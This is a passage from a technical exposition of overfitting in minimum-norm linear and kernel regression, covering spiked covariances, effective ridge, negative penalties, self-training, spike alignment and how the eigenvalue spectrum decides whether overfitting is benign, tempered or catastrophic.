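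A sharper formula follows from the projection P onto the span of the training inputs. Without label noise, the interpolator equals Pβ, so the j-th diagonal entry of P is the fraction of βⱼ that remains in the j-th coefficient. The matrix identity that removed a spike from XXᵀ in the noise calculation also turns this entry into

λⱼq/(1 + λⱼq), with q = zⱼᵀA⁻¹zⱼ.

When n is large, q is nearly the same number for every direction, because taking a single direction out of XXᵀ hardly changes the trace of its inverse. Writing κ for 1/q gives the learned fraction λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ). The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is n. So κ solves

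Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ) = n.

The n examples provide a total of n units of learning, and the eigenvalues determine how these are divided among the directions. When the bulk is large, most of this total comes from directions whose eigenvalues are far below κ. The total is then about T/κ, which again gives κ ≈ T/n.

Let D be the sum of the squared learned fractions. Then

signal error ≈ Σⱼ λⱼβⱼ²[κ/(λⱼ + κ)]² / (1 − D/n),

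noise error ≈ σ² · (D/n) / (1 − D/n).

Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain the shared denominator with a simpler, equivalent problem, in which the learner observes each coefficient directly with Gaussian noise and shrinks it using a ridge penalty κ. The variance of that noise is proportional to the interpolator's total test error, not to σ², because signal that the fit fails to learn acts like additional label noise and adds error to the estimates of the other coefficients. The excess risk is therefore the unlearned signal plus D/n times the total test error, which itself includes the excess risk. Solving for the excess risk gives the denominator.

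Hastie and colleagues proved a version of this result for inputs with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. In *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021), Simon and colleagues analyze kernel regression and wide neural networks in these terms and call the fixed total a conservation law. Cheng and Montanari extended the formula to infinitely many dimensions and to some inputs with dependent coordinates in *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022). When d/n stays bounded and the regression includes an explicit penalty, the formula's relative error falls roughly as 1/√n for the signal and 1/n for the noise. When d is much larger than n, the error bound grows with the cube of d/n, and at n = 1,000 and d = 100,000 it is too large to guarantee anything.

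When all eigenvalues are equal, every learned fraction is n/d, and the formula can be checked directly. It gives a signal error of (1 − n/d) times the null risk, which is exact on average. It gives a noise error of σ²n/(d − n), while the exact average for Gaussian inputs is σ²n/(d − n − 1).

The formula also reproduces the earlier noise estimate, since D/n is about k/n + n/R_k when the spikes lie far above κ and the bulk far below it. Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive a bound of this form with an extra factor, the squared ratio between the last eigenvalue above κ and the next one below it. The factor matters little when the spectrum decays smoothly, but in the running example with ε = 0.0001 it is a hundred million, so the formula itself is better for spiked covariances.

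### The three versions of the example

Solving the equation for κ in the running example gives the following values.

| Bulk eigenvalue ε | Effective ridge κ | Learned fraction of a spike | Signal error, as a share of the null risk | Noise error | Excess risk if \|β\|² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.501 | 0.252 | 0.013 | 0.264 |
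| 0.1 | 9.91 | 0.092 | 0.833 | 0.010 | 0.844 |

The noise error halves from top to bottom, while the signal error rises more than eight-thousandfold. At ε = 0.1 the interpolator does only slightly better than always predicting zero. The contrast is greater with a stronger signal. If |β|² were 100, the excess risk at ε = 0.1 would be about 83, of which label noise would contribute 0.01.

A bulk that does its job therefore has to meet two requirements at once. It needs many more than n directions, so that R_k is much larger than n and the noise spreads thinly. Its trace T must also be well below n times the spike eigenvalue λ, so that the spikes stand far above κ. For a flat bulk of m directions, the requirements combine to

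n ≪ m ≪ nλ/ε.

There is room between the two limits only if a spike is much larger than a single bulk eigenvalue. At ε = 0.0001 the ratio λ/ε is 10,000, which leaves ample room. At ε = 0.1 the ratio is 10, and more data cannot fix the problem, because learning the spikes requires many more than 10,000 examples and spreading the noise over the bulk requires far fewer than 100,000. With |β|² = 1, the formula gives a lowest excess risk of about 0.33 among sample sizes where the model interpolates, near n = 14,500.

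### Negative ridge penalties

If the bulk imposes too large a penalty on the spikes, a negative explicit penalty can offset part of it. Ridge regression with an explicit penalty μ gives the coefficients Xᵀ(XXᵀ + μI)⁻¹y and changes the implicit penalty on the spikes from T to T + μ. The penalty μ can be negative as long as XXᵀ + μI remains positive definite. The fit then overshoots the training labels instead of interpolating them.

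Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez proved in 2020 that the best ridge penalty can be negative in a model with one spike, as Tsigler and Bartlett recount. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) notes that Kobak and colleagues also observed this on real data. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the rule behind it for a few equally strong predictors and very many pure-noise ones. Ridge regression on k true predictors works best with a total penalty of kσ²/|β|². The noise predictors already supply a penalty, so the best explicit penalty is the total minus what they supply, which is negative when they supply more than the total.

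In the running example with |β|² = 1, the best total penalty by this rule is 10. At ε = 0.01 the bulk contributes 1,000, so the explicit penalty should be −990, which is not feasible because the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is only about 810. The rule applies in the limit of a very large bulk, where UUᵀ is exactly T times the identity. With a hundred bulk directions per example, the remaining overlap between training inputs matters increasingly as μ approaches −810, and the noise error grows sharply.

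Adding the term μ/κ to the left-hand side of the equation for κ accounts for this. The best penalty is then about −560, which lowers the excess risk from 0.264 to 0.156. The noise error rises from 0.013 to 0.063, but the signal error falls from 0.252 to 0.093. At ε = 0.1 the best penalty is about −6,200, and it reduces the excess risk only from 0.84 to 0.74. At ε = 0.0001 there is little signal left to recover in the spikes, and a positive penalty of about 25 is best. It reduces the noise that the bulk absorbs and lowers the excess risk from 0.020 to 0.011.

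Tsigler and Bartlett give conditions for a flat bulk of m directions and independent coordinates. They set the penalty to

μ = −T + ξε√(nm),

which removes most of the implicit penalty and leaves a margin controlled by ξ. The noise bound becomes σ²(k/n + 1/ξ²), up to constants, and the bound on the signal error along the spikes shrinks by a factor ξ²n/m compared with no explicit penalty. Choosing ξ² of order n/k keeps the noise bound at order k/n. This is a clear gain when m/n is much larger than n/k and label noise is low enough for the signal error to dominate. In the running example both ratios are 100, so their bounds show no gain, although the formula does.

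A positive penalty cannot undo bleeding, since it adds to the shrinkage. It can only reduce contamination, as Muthukumar and colleagues point out. Hastie and colleagues found that when the eigenvalues are equal, the best positive penalty still gives strictly lower risk than the minimum-norm interpolator. In a model between the two cases, using no explicit penalty is best. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe this model as regression on many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, with 20 examples per hidden variable. Each additional measurement raises both the spikes and the bulk trace, so the learned fraction of the signal hardly changes while the noise spreads over more directions. In their plots, the interpolator has the lowest test error when there are many measurements per example.

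*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derives the exact limiting risk of ridge regression with a general quadratic penalty, which explains why the optimal penalty can be negative. It also shows that the effect extends to certain two-layer neural networks, where zero or negative regularisation does better than a positive penalty.

### Fitting a model to its own predictions

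One minimum-norm fit multiplies each coefficient by its learned fraction, on average. A further fit to the model's own predictions multiplies it by that fraction again. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analysed this procedure, known as self-training. They fit the minimum-norm interpolator to noisy labels, draw n fresh inputs, label them with the model's predictions, and fit a new interpolator to those. Each round projects the current coefficients onto the span of n new random inputs. If the covariance has one spike with eigenvalue s and bulk eigenvalues of 1, and the true coefficients lie along the spike, the fraction of the signal that survives t extra rounds is

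[s/(s + τ)]^(t+1), with τ = d/n − 1.

Here τ is the effective ridge κ. The error from the original label noise shrinks much faster when s is large, by a factor of 1 + τ per round, because each projection discards most of what lies in the bulk.

Because signal and noise shrink at different rates, the risk is U-shaped in the number of rounds of self-training. For d = 2n, s = 25, σ² = 1 and |β|² = 1, the null risk is 25, and the formulas give an excess risk of 1.07 after the original fit, 0.69 after one round of self-training and 0.62 after two. The excess risk then rises to 0.71 after three rounds and about 3.1 after ten, and it eventually reaches the null risk. With no spike (s = 1), signal and noise shrink at the same rate, and the risk is not U-shaped.

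These results assume Gaussian inputs that are new and independent in every round. Wu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a noise ratio of 0.4, the test error fell and then rose over the rounds, and with a ratio of 0.8 it kept falling for longer. In their simulations with one strong spike, the best number of rounds worked better than the best ridge penalty, but they did not prove that this holds in general.

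Self-training loses signal because later rounds don't use the original labels. Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, studied a variant that fits each new ridge regression to a mix of the original labels and the previous model's predictions on the same inputs. They compared it with every method that rescales the data's principal directions by a fixed function of the sample eigenvalues, a class that includes ridge regression and gradient descent. If d grows in proportion to n, the covariance has s spikes of different sizes, and the signal has a part along each spike and a part in the bulk, then s rounds with the right penalties achieve the lowest limiting risk in this class, and fewer rounds cannot. The minimum-norm interpolator, ridge regression with any single penalty and regression on the leading principal components all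 have strictly higher risk. Of the s + 1 penalties in the optimal procedure, s are negative. Without spikes, a single ridge fit with a positive penalty of dσ²/|β|² is optimal.

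## Spike strength and alignment in the one-spike model

For a general covariance, the signal error depends on the effective ridge κ, which depends on every eigenvalue. With a single spike over a flat bulk, the equations reduce to a short formula that shows what happens as the spike grows. Li and Sonthalia analysed this case in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*. They found that when there are many coefficients per example, strengthening the spike first increases the excess risk without limit, and only a much stronger spike brings it down to zero.

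### The exact risk

Choose units in which every bulk eigenvalue is 1. The spike is a direction u with eigenvalue 1 + γ, so γ is the variance it has beyond the bulk. Let n and d grow together with the ratio c = d/n fixed, and write β_u for the component of β along u. For c > 1, Li and Sonthalia prove that the excess risk tends to

σ²/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c)·[|β|² + β_u²·(γc² − 2γc − γ²)/(γ + c)²].

The bulk's distribution must be rotationally invariant but need not be Gaussian. The spike can be as strong as γ = d, whereas many earlier results assume a bounded largest eigenvalue.

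Separating the part of β on the spike from the rest makes the formula easier to read:

σ²/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c)·(|β|² − β_u²) + (1 − 1/c)·(1 + γ)·(c/(c + γ))²·β_u².

Label noise adds exactly as much risk as it would without a spike. When c is large, almost all the signal in the bulk directions is lost. Along the spike, the risk is about (c/(c + γ))² times the null risk (1 + γ)β_u².

The general risk formula gives the same result, because here κ = c − 1 and the learned fraction of the spike is (1 + γ)/(c + γ). Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, derived an equivalent expression in the same way for noiseless labels. Their simulations with 3,000 input dimensions matched it closely.

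Suppose β has length 1 and lies entirely on the spike. With ten coefficients per example (c = 10), the formula gives the following values.

| γ | Null risk | Learned fraction | Signal error | Signal error as a share of the null risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.55 | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.00009 |

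As the spike strengthens, the signal error rises and then falls because it is a product of two factors. A stronger spike increases the signal's variance but leaves a smaller share of the signal unlearned. The increase in variance has the larger effect until the spike's eigenvalue reaches κ, which happens at γ = c − 2. At that point the interpolator learns exactly half of the coefficient, and the signal error peaks at c/4.

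### What "catastrophic" means here

Li and Sonthalia then let c grow and classify the outcome by the limit of the excess risk. The noise error σ²/(c − 1) goes to zero as c grows, so this limit depends only on the signal. For β of length 1 along the spike, the simplified formula reproduces all of their limits. In the table, φ is any positive constant, and the last column is not part of their classification.

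| How γ grows with c | Signal error tends to | Regime | Share of the null risk tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1 + γ | Tempered | 1 |
| Grows more slowly than c | Infinity | Catastrophic | 1 |
| γ = φc | Infinity | Catastrophic | 1/(1 + φ)² |
| Faster than c, more slowly than c² | Infinity | Catastrophic | 0 |
| γ = φc² | 1/φ | Tempered | 0 |
| Faster than c² | 0 | Benign | 0 |

Any part of β in the bulk adds nearly its whole null risk, so overfitting can be benign only if β lies along the spike. If β is perpendicular to the spike, the excess risk tends to |β|² however strong the spike is.

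The regimes are correct by their definition, but they are a poor guide to how much the model learned. At c = 100 and γ = 1, the signal error is 1.94 and the null risk is 2, so the interpolator has learned almost nothing, yet the regime for constant γ is tempered. At γ = 1,000, the signal error is 8.2, in the middle of the catastrophic band, but it is less than 1% of the null risk of 1,001. Relative to the null risk, the error falls steadily as γ grows and is small once γ is far above c. *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator* (2019) uses this relative measure. It treats a fixed number of spikes whose sizes grow with n while d/n tends to infinity, and finds that the risk vanishes relative to the null risk.

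The absolute error measures how close the predictions come to the best possible ones, and the relative error measures how much of the signal the model has learned. Both can matter for the same model, for example when c = 10, γ = 100 and σ² = 1. The expected squared test error is then 1.86, of which 1 is unavoidable label noise, 0.11 is noise error and 0.75 is signal error. This is nearly double the best possible error, a serious loss if the application needs predictions accurate to the level of the label noise. But always predicting zero would give an error of 102, so the model has learned most of the signal.

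The divergence also depends on what we hold fixed while the spike grows. If β keeps its length, a stronger spike makes the labels vary more, so there is more signal to miss. If the labels keep the same variance, the signal error never diverges. The running example with 1,000 training points keeps the spikes at 1 and shrinks the bulk, so its signal errors are relative errors in the units used here. Its version with ε = 0.0001 has c ≈ 100 and γ ≈ c² ≈ 10,000. The signal error is about 1 in the units of Li and Sonthalia, where the regime is tempered, and 0.0001 in the units of the running example.

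They also consider γ = d, where the spike has as much variance as the whole bulk. Their limit takes n to infinity before c, which puts this case in the benign row. For finite n and large c, the signal error is about c²/γ = d/n², which is small only if d is much smaller than n². With 1,000 examples and 100,000 dimensions, the signal error is about 0.1.

Positive ridge penalties do not remove the catastrophic band. Li and Sonthalia set γ = c and tried penalties of 1, c, c² and dc, and the risk grew with c in every case. This is expected, because a positive penalty only adds to the shrinkage.

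### Visible spikes and learned spikes

A spike can be strong enough to produce an isolated eigenvalue in the sample spectrum but still too weak for the interpolator to learn. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché worked out in 2005 when the isolated eigenvalue appears, and this is called the BBP transition after them.

Li and Sonthalia place the transition at γ = (1 + √c)², but the correct threshold is the classical one, γ = √c. Baik and Silverstein state it as a true eigenvalue of 1 + √c, and *Augmented James–Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions* (2026) gives the same condition. The value (1 + √c)² is instead the upper edge of the packed group of sample eigenvalues. A visible spike with true eigenvalue 1 + γ produces a sample eigenvalue near (1 + γ)(1 + c/γ), which reaches that edge exactly when γ = √c.

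For c = 10, the two thresholds are 3.2 and 17.3. A spike with γ = 10 would be classed as undetectable under the higher threshold, but it produces a sample eigenvalue near 22, well above the bulk edge at 17.3.

Learning requires γ of order c, which is much larger than √c when c is large. At the moment the spike becomes visible, the learned fraction is only 1/√c, or 0.32 for c = 10 and 0.1 for c = 100. The three versions of the running example, where c is about 100, fall on different sides of the two thresholds:

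- At ε = 0.1, γ is 9. The spikes are just too weak to be visible, and the interpolator learns 9% of each coefficient.
- At ε = 0.01, γ is 99. The spikes are plainly visible, but the interpolator learns only half of each coefficient.
- At ε = 0.0001, γ is 9,999, and the interpolator learns 99%.

Anyone who inspects the sample spectrum before fitting could therefore see ten clear spikes and still get a model that halves the signal.

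Even when the sample eigenvalue is isolated, its eigenvector is an inaccurate estimate of the spike direction u. As *Augmented James–Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions* notes, the angle between the two does not go to zero when d and n grow in proportion. By the standard formula, the squared cosine of that angle tends to (1 − c/γ²)/(1 + c/γ), which is 0.45 at c = γ = 10. The interpolator's learned fraction there is a little higher, 0.55, because it equals the squared length of the projection of u onto the span of all training inputs, and some of u lies along the other sample eigenvectors. For the same reason, the interpolator learns something even from a spike too weak to detect.

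The same scale appears when the sample size stays fixed and the dimension d grows. *Recovery Limits for Eigenvector Alignment in HDLSS Spiked Covariance Models* (2026) studies spikes that grow linearly with d in this setting, so that γ is a constant multiple of c. The sample eigenvectors then neither converge to the true ones nor become perpendicular to them.

### When a target along the spike helps

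One might expect that a target aligned with the spike is always easier to learn. To test this, Li and Sonthalia hold the length of β fixed, turn it towards u and ask whether the excess risk falls. It does so only when

γ > c(c − 2).

The condition compares the error from a unit of β² in the bulk, 1 − 1/c, with the error from a unit on the spike. The error on the spike is (1 + γ)(c/(c + γ))² times as large, so for c = 10 it is smaller than the error in the bulk only when γ > 80. At γ = 10, a unit of β² gives a signal error of 2.48 on the spike and 0.9 in the bulk.

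The paper also compares this condition with its threshold for the spike to be visible, and the two curves cross at c ≈ 4.21. For smaller c, alignment can help before the spike is visible, and for larger c, alignment can do harm even when the spike is visible. Both effects also occur with the classical threshold, but the crossing is then at c ≈ 2.62. For example, at c = 3 and γ = 5, alignment helps and the spike is visible, although γ is below the paper's threshold of 7.5.

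The error divided by the null risk always falls as β turns towards the spike, because the interpolator misses a smaller share of the signal on the spike than in the bulk for every γ > 0. In the example with c = 10 and γ = 10, the target on the spike has the larger absolute error, but the interpolator misses 23% of its variance, against 90% for the target in the bulk. Watanabe and colleagues also divide by the null risk, and find the error lowest when the spike is strong and the target is well aligned with it. Their conclusion appears to conflict with that of Li and Sonthalia because of this normalisation, but the underlying formulas agree.

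Watanabe and colleagues also show how alignment affects training in a two-layer linear network, whose output is linear in the input but depends on the product of the two layers' weights. If training starts from very small weights, it ends close to the minimum-norm interpolator. The weights first grow along Σβ, the correlation between inputs and labels, which is tilted towards the spike, and later turn towards β. The initial growth rate is proportional to the length of Σβ. When γ = 20 and the cosine between β and the spike is 0.3, the rate is about 6.4 times what it would be without a spike. This part of their analysis assumes far more examples than dimensions, so it describes the order in which the network learns, not how it overfits.

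### Labels that weight spike and bulk differently

So far the labels have been linear in x, plus noise. Li and Sonthalia also consider a misspecified case, where the labels depend on two components of the input that the learner sees only as a sum. Write x = z + v, where z lies along the spike with variance γ, and v has variance 1 in every direction, including along u. The labels are

y = α_Z·βᵀz + α_A·βᵀv + w,

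with different weights α_Z and α_A. If α_A = 0, for instance, the labels depend on a clean quantity z, and v is measurement error in the inputs.

For Gaussian inputs, this problem reduces to the previous one. The best predictor from x uses a weighted average of the two weights along the spike, (γα_Z + α_A)/(1 + γ). What remains is a random quantity with variance

S = (α_Z − α_A)²·β_u²·γ/(1 + γ),

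which is independent of x. Nothing computed from x can predict it, so it behaves as label noise. The risk formula for the misspecified case is the well-specified formula with σ² + S in place of σ², with the averaged coefficient on the spike, and with S itself added.

This explains several of their findings. They report that overfitting in the misspecified case is never benign, because they subtract only σ² from the test error and count S as excess. If β lies on the spike and γ grows faster than c², their excess risk tends to (α_Z − α_A)²|β|², which is the limit of S. Overfitting is therefore still benign in this case compared with the best predictor that sees only x.

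The formula also shows double descent, a peak in test error near d = n followed by a second fall, even when σ² = 0. Here S acts as label noise and causes the usual peak, which disappears when β is perpendicular to the spike because S is then zero.

Alignment helps only when α_Z/α_A lies in a certain range, which tends to 0 < α_Z/α_A < 2 for γ far above c². Outside this range, the unpredictable part on the spike, (α_Z − α_A)², is larger than the signal α_A² that the interpolator would lose in the bulk. So alignment can be harmful when the label depends very strongly on the spike, which Li and Sonthalia call counterintuitive. This happens because z can be recovered from x only up to an error of variance 1, and the weight α_Z multiplies that error.

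At γ = c the range shrinks as c grows. If the labels depend on the spike part half as strongly as on the bulk part, alignment helps for c between 2 and about 8.3 and hurts otherwise. (The paper's text gives this ratio as 2, but its formula and plot fit one half.)

### Test labels that depend on the spike differently

Li and Sonthalia also give results for the case where the weights α_Z and α_A change between training and test. They call this covariate shift, though the change is in how the labels depend on the inputs, and the inputs can keep the same distribution.

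A change in the spike's weight is the harmful case. The interpolator learns the old weight more accurately as γ grows, so its error is about γβ_u² times the squared change in weight. This error diverges for any γ that grows with c, including values for which overfitting would otherwise be benign. With c = 10, γ = 1,000 and β on the spike, halving α_Z from 1 to 0.5 at test time raises the signal error from 0.09 to about 241. Always predicting zero would give 251, so the error is catastrophic in relative terms too.

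Changing the bulk's weight has much less effect. If α_Z stays the same, the regimes follow the earlier pattern in γ, except that overfitting is usually tempered where it would have been benign. With γ = d and β along the spike, the limit of the excess risk is (α_Z − α̃_A)²|β|², where α̃_A is the bulk's weight at test time. This is zero when α̃_A equals α_Z, even if the training labels used a different α_A, because the model learns α_Z from the strong spike and its predictions match test labels that weight both parts by α_Z.

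The general theorem also covers a change in the spike's variance between training and test. With c = 10 and γ = 100 during training, the interpolator underestimates the spike's coefficient by about 8%. If γ is 1,000 at test time, the same underestimate contributes ten times as much to the signal error, which rises from 0.75 to 6.8.

### Experiments with nonlinear networks

Li and Sonthalia trained three-layer ReLU networks on the same kind of data to see whether the effect of alignment also changes sign in these networks. They used 500 examples in 750 dimensions, a hidden width of 1,000 and a spike with γ = d, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

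The published paper describes the results in two incompatible ways. According to the text, alignment hurts at α_Z = 0.1, helps at 1 and hurts at 10. According to the plot captions, it helps at 0.1, has a mixed effect at 1 and hurts at 4. For c = 1.5 and α_A = 1, the linear theory predicts that alignment helps when α_Z is between 0.67 and 1.33, which matches the text but not the captions. In both versions, alignment hurts when the labels depend strongly on the spike.

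In a second experiment they added an artificial spike to MNIST digit images and trained networks for 1,000 epochs, with α_Z and α_A each set to 1 or 4. They report a similar pattern. However, the images are not a flat bulk, because their pixel values are not centred and the data have strong directions of their own. The experiments also do not establish that the networks fitted every label, and the networks in the first experiment trained for only 100 epochs with a small learning rate. The results are therefore evidence about alignment more than about benign overfitting.

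### More than one spike

Li and Sonthalia prove the one-spike case and leave several spikes to future work. In the general equation for κ, each spike far above κ takes up one of the n units of learning. A fixed number of spikes should therefore not change κ in the limit, and each spike should follow the one-spike formula separately.

If the number of spikes k grows in proportion to n, the remaining directions have only n − k units to share. With all k spikes far above κ,

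κ ≈ (d − n)/(n − k), and noise error ≈ σ²·[k/(n − k) + 1/(c − 1)].

The noise error then depends on the spikes. At c = 10, one strong spike for every ten examples raises κ from 9 to 10 but doubles the noise error, from 0.11σ² to 0.22σ². With one spike for every two examples, κ is 18 and the noise error is 1.11σ². Adding more bulk directions cannot remove the term k/(n − k), so overfitting is benign only if k/n tends to zero, as the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues also requires.

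## Spectral decay and dimension: which spectra are benign, tempered or catastrophic

In a spiked covariance, a wide gap separates the spikes from the bulk. In many other spectra, the eigenvalues decline gradually, and more of them exceed the effective ridge κ as the number of examples n grows. For these spectra, whether overfitting is benign depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay and whether the dimension grows with n.

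### A fixed spectrum or a growing bulk

The noise error is of order σ²(k/n + n/R_k), where k is the first index at which r_k exceeds a constant multiple of n. Suppose the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and eigenvalues i^(−α) for some α > 1. The eigenvalues after the k-th add up to about k^(1−α)/(α − 1), and the largest of them is about k^(−α), so r_k is about k/(α − 1). It exceeds n only when k exceeds about (α − 1)n. The number of spikes k is therefore proportional to n, so k/n does not shrink with more data.

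Slower decay would make r_k larger relative to k, but at α = 1 the eigenvalues already have an infinite sum, so the inputs would have infinite total variance. Keeping the sum finite at α = 1 takes an extra logarithmic factor. Bartlett and colleagues proved that for eigenvalues of the form i^(−α)·ln^(−β)(i + 1), overfitting is benign exactly when α = 1 and β > 1. With β = 2, r_k is about k ln k and R_k about k ln² k. The bulk starts near k = n/ln n, and k/n and n/R_k are both of order 1/ln n, as Adamczak and colleagues also find. The noise error therefore vanishes slowly, and to leading order going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

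Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the dimension d is finite and can grow with n. In the second example of Bartlett and colleagues, the spikes decay quickly, with eigenvalues of order e^(−i/τ) for a constant τ, and every one of the d eigenvalues also gets the same small amount ε. The bulk trace is εd, so κ is about εd/n. The spikes fall below that level after about τ ln(n/(εd)) directions. The noise error is then of order

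σ²[τ ln(n/(εd))/n + n/d].

Overfitting is benign exactly when three conditions hold:

- The dimension d grows faster than n, so that the bulk can spread the noise.
- The bulk trace εd grows more slowly than n, so that κ tends to zero and the leading spikes survive.
- The bulk trace is not exponentially small in n.

The last condition is needed because a very weak bulk, though it does less damage to the signal, leaves more of the fast-decaying spikes above κ, and each of those adds σ²/n to the noise error. Take n = 1,000, τ = 1 and d = 100,000. With ε = 0.0001, κ is 0.01 and only four or five spikes lie above it, so the noise error is about 0.015σ². If the trace of the whole bulk were instead 10^(−100), κ would be 10^(−103) and about 237 spikes would lie above it. The noise error would then be about 0.3σ², even though there are still a hundred bulk directions per example.

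In finite dimension, overfitting can be benign even if the bulk is not flat. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−a) for i up to d, with a < 1. The eigenvalues add up to about d^(1−a)/(1 − a). The noise error vanishes if d grows faster than n, and κ vanishes if d^(1−a) grows more slowly than n. For a = 1/2, both happen when d grows faster than n but more slowly than n². Bartlett and colleagues conclude that constant or slowly decaying eigenvalues in a very high but finite dimension are the generic case of benign overfitting, and that the infinite-dimensional case is unusual.

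### Power laws and the kernel theorem

Kernel regression is the main source of infinite spectra with smooth decay. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and it has an expansion

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …,

where the functions φᵢ are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 over the input distribution. Kernel interpolation is the same as minimum-norm regression on the features √λᵢ·φᵢ(x), so the λᵢ take the place of the covariance eigenvalues. Their sum is the average of K(x, x).

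Mallinar and colleagues started from the general risk formula, which treats these features as independent Gaussian variables, and kept the kernel and the true function fixed. As n grows, κ tends to zero, so the interpolator eventually learns every direction that carries signal and the signal error vanishes. Only the noise error can then keep the excess risk above zero.

For a power law, the limit takes a few lines to derive. The learned fraction of direction i is s(i) = 1/(1 + κi^α). When n is large, sums over i are close to integrals, and the equation for κ becomes ∫s(i)di = n. Integrating by parts gives −∫i·s′(i)di = n, and differentiating s shows that −i·s′(i) = α·s(i)(1 − s(i)). With D for the sum of the squared learned fractions, as before, this means

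n = α(n − D), so D/n = 1 − 1/α, and

noise error = σ²·(D/n)/(1 − D/n) = (α − 1)σ².

Mallinar and colleagues derived this result by cancelling more complicated terms, and suspected that a simpler derivation existed. The limit is a positive constant, so every power law with α > 1 is tempered. More data does not help because a power law looks the same at every scale. As κ falls, the interpolator starts to partly learn new directions, but partly learned directions remain the same share of the total. The noise adds 0.1σ² to the risk at α = 1.1 and 2σ² at α = 3.

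Their theorem also shows that the logarithmic spectrum of Bartlett and colleagues is benign and that any spectrum decaying at least as fast as i^(−ln i) is catastrophic. For example, with eigenvalues e^(−i), the learned fraction drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a few directions of the n-th, so n − D is about 1 and the noise error is about nσ².

A fixed positive ridge penalty makes all of these spectra benign, but the fit no longer reproduces the training labels exactly. The penalty acts like a very large flat bulk, and because the tail of a fixed spectrum shrinks as n grows, the penalty eventually absorbs nearly all of the label noise. Mallinar and colleagues expect early stopping to have a similar effect in very wide networks.

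### Laplace, ReLU and Gaussian kernels

The Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/w), has eigenvalues that decay like i^(−(d+1)/d) when the data lie on a d-dimensional surface. So α − 1 = 1/d, and the excess risk tends to σ²/d. That is σ² on a line, 0.1σ² in ten dimensions and 0.01σ² in a hundred. Overfitting is therefore tempered in every fixed dimension, though it can be close to benign when d is large.

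For inputs on a sphere, the tangent kernel of a ReLU network has the same decay and therefore the same limit. This kernel describes how a very wide ReLU network learns when its weights stay close to their starting values. Mallinar and colleagues note that a suitable choice of activation function yields practically any kernel on the sphere, including catastrophic ones.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/w²), is much smoother. Its eigenvalues decay roughly like e^(−i^(2/d)), which is faster than any power law, so it is catastrophic in every fixed dimension. Putting this decay into the equation for κ gives a noise error proportional to n^(2/d), so the harm appears more slowly in higher dimensions. In two dimensions the error grows linearly with n, whereas in 20 dimensions a thousandfold increase in data only doubles it.

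Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions with inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere and labels that were pure noise of variance 1, so the correct prediction was always zero. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the error of the Gaussian kernel fell towards zero as n grew. Without a penalty, the error of the Laplace kernel levelled off and that of the Gaussian kernel diverged. In the diverging case, a higher dimension lowered the error at a given n and delayed the point where it began to rise.

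They also built an artificial problem with independent Gaussian features and exact power-law eigenvalues. At n = 1,024, the test error was already close to ασ², which is the label noise plus the predicted excess. In another experiment, the Laplace kernel's test error plateau appeared to fall in proportion to 1/d.

None of these standard kernels is benign in fixed dimension without a penalty. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no well-known kernel whose eigenvalues decay more slowly than every power law with α > 1, and they posed finding one as an open problem.

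### The ratio k/r_k

Mallinar and colleagues conjectured that overfitting is benign when the eigenvalues decay more slowly than every power law, tempered when they follow a power law, and catastrophic when they decay faster than every power law. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, found a precise criterion. For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many positive eigenvalues, overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero as k grows, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity.

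If k/r_k is small, the directions after the k-th can absorb much more noise than the first k would, and if it is large, they can absorb almost none. The table applies this criterion to the spectra above.

| Eigenvalues | r_k, roughly | Limit of k/r_k | Noise error for large n | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i ln² i) | k ln k | 0 | about σ²/ln n | Benign |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | k/(α − 1) | α − 1 | (α − 1)σ² | Tempered |
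| i^(−(d+1)/d) (Laplace kernel) | dk | 1/d | σ²/d | Tempered |
| e^(−i^(2/d)), d > 2 (Gaussian kernel) | (d/2)·k^(1−2/d) | Infinity | proportional to σ²n^(2/d) | Catastrophic |
| e^(−i) | 1.6 | Infinity | about σ²n | Catastrophic |

For power laws, the limit of k/r_k equals the noise error divided by σ². In general, the limit only determines whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic, and the criterion does not apply when k/r_k has no limit.

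It also does not apply to spectra that change with n, such as a spiked covariance with a growing bulk. For these, Zhou and colleagues arrive at the same condition as Bartlett and colleagues, that k/n and n/R_k must both tend to zero. They define k differently, as the first index at which k + r_k reaches n.

Zhou and colleagues do not compare the interpolator with the best possible predictor. Their *cost of overfitting* is the interpolator's test error divided by that of ridge regression with the best nonnegative penalty. Whatever the true function is, this ratio is at most 1/(1 − D/n), which is in turn at most

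1/[(1 − k/n)²(1 − n/R_k)]

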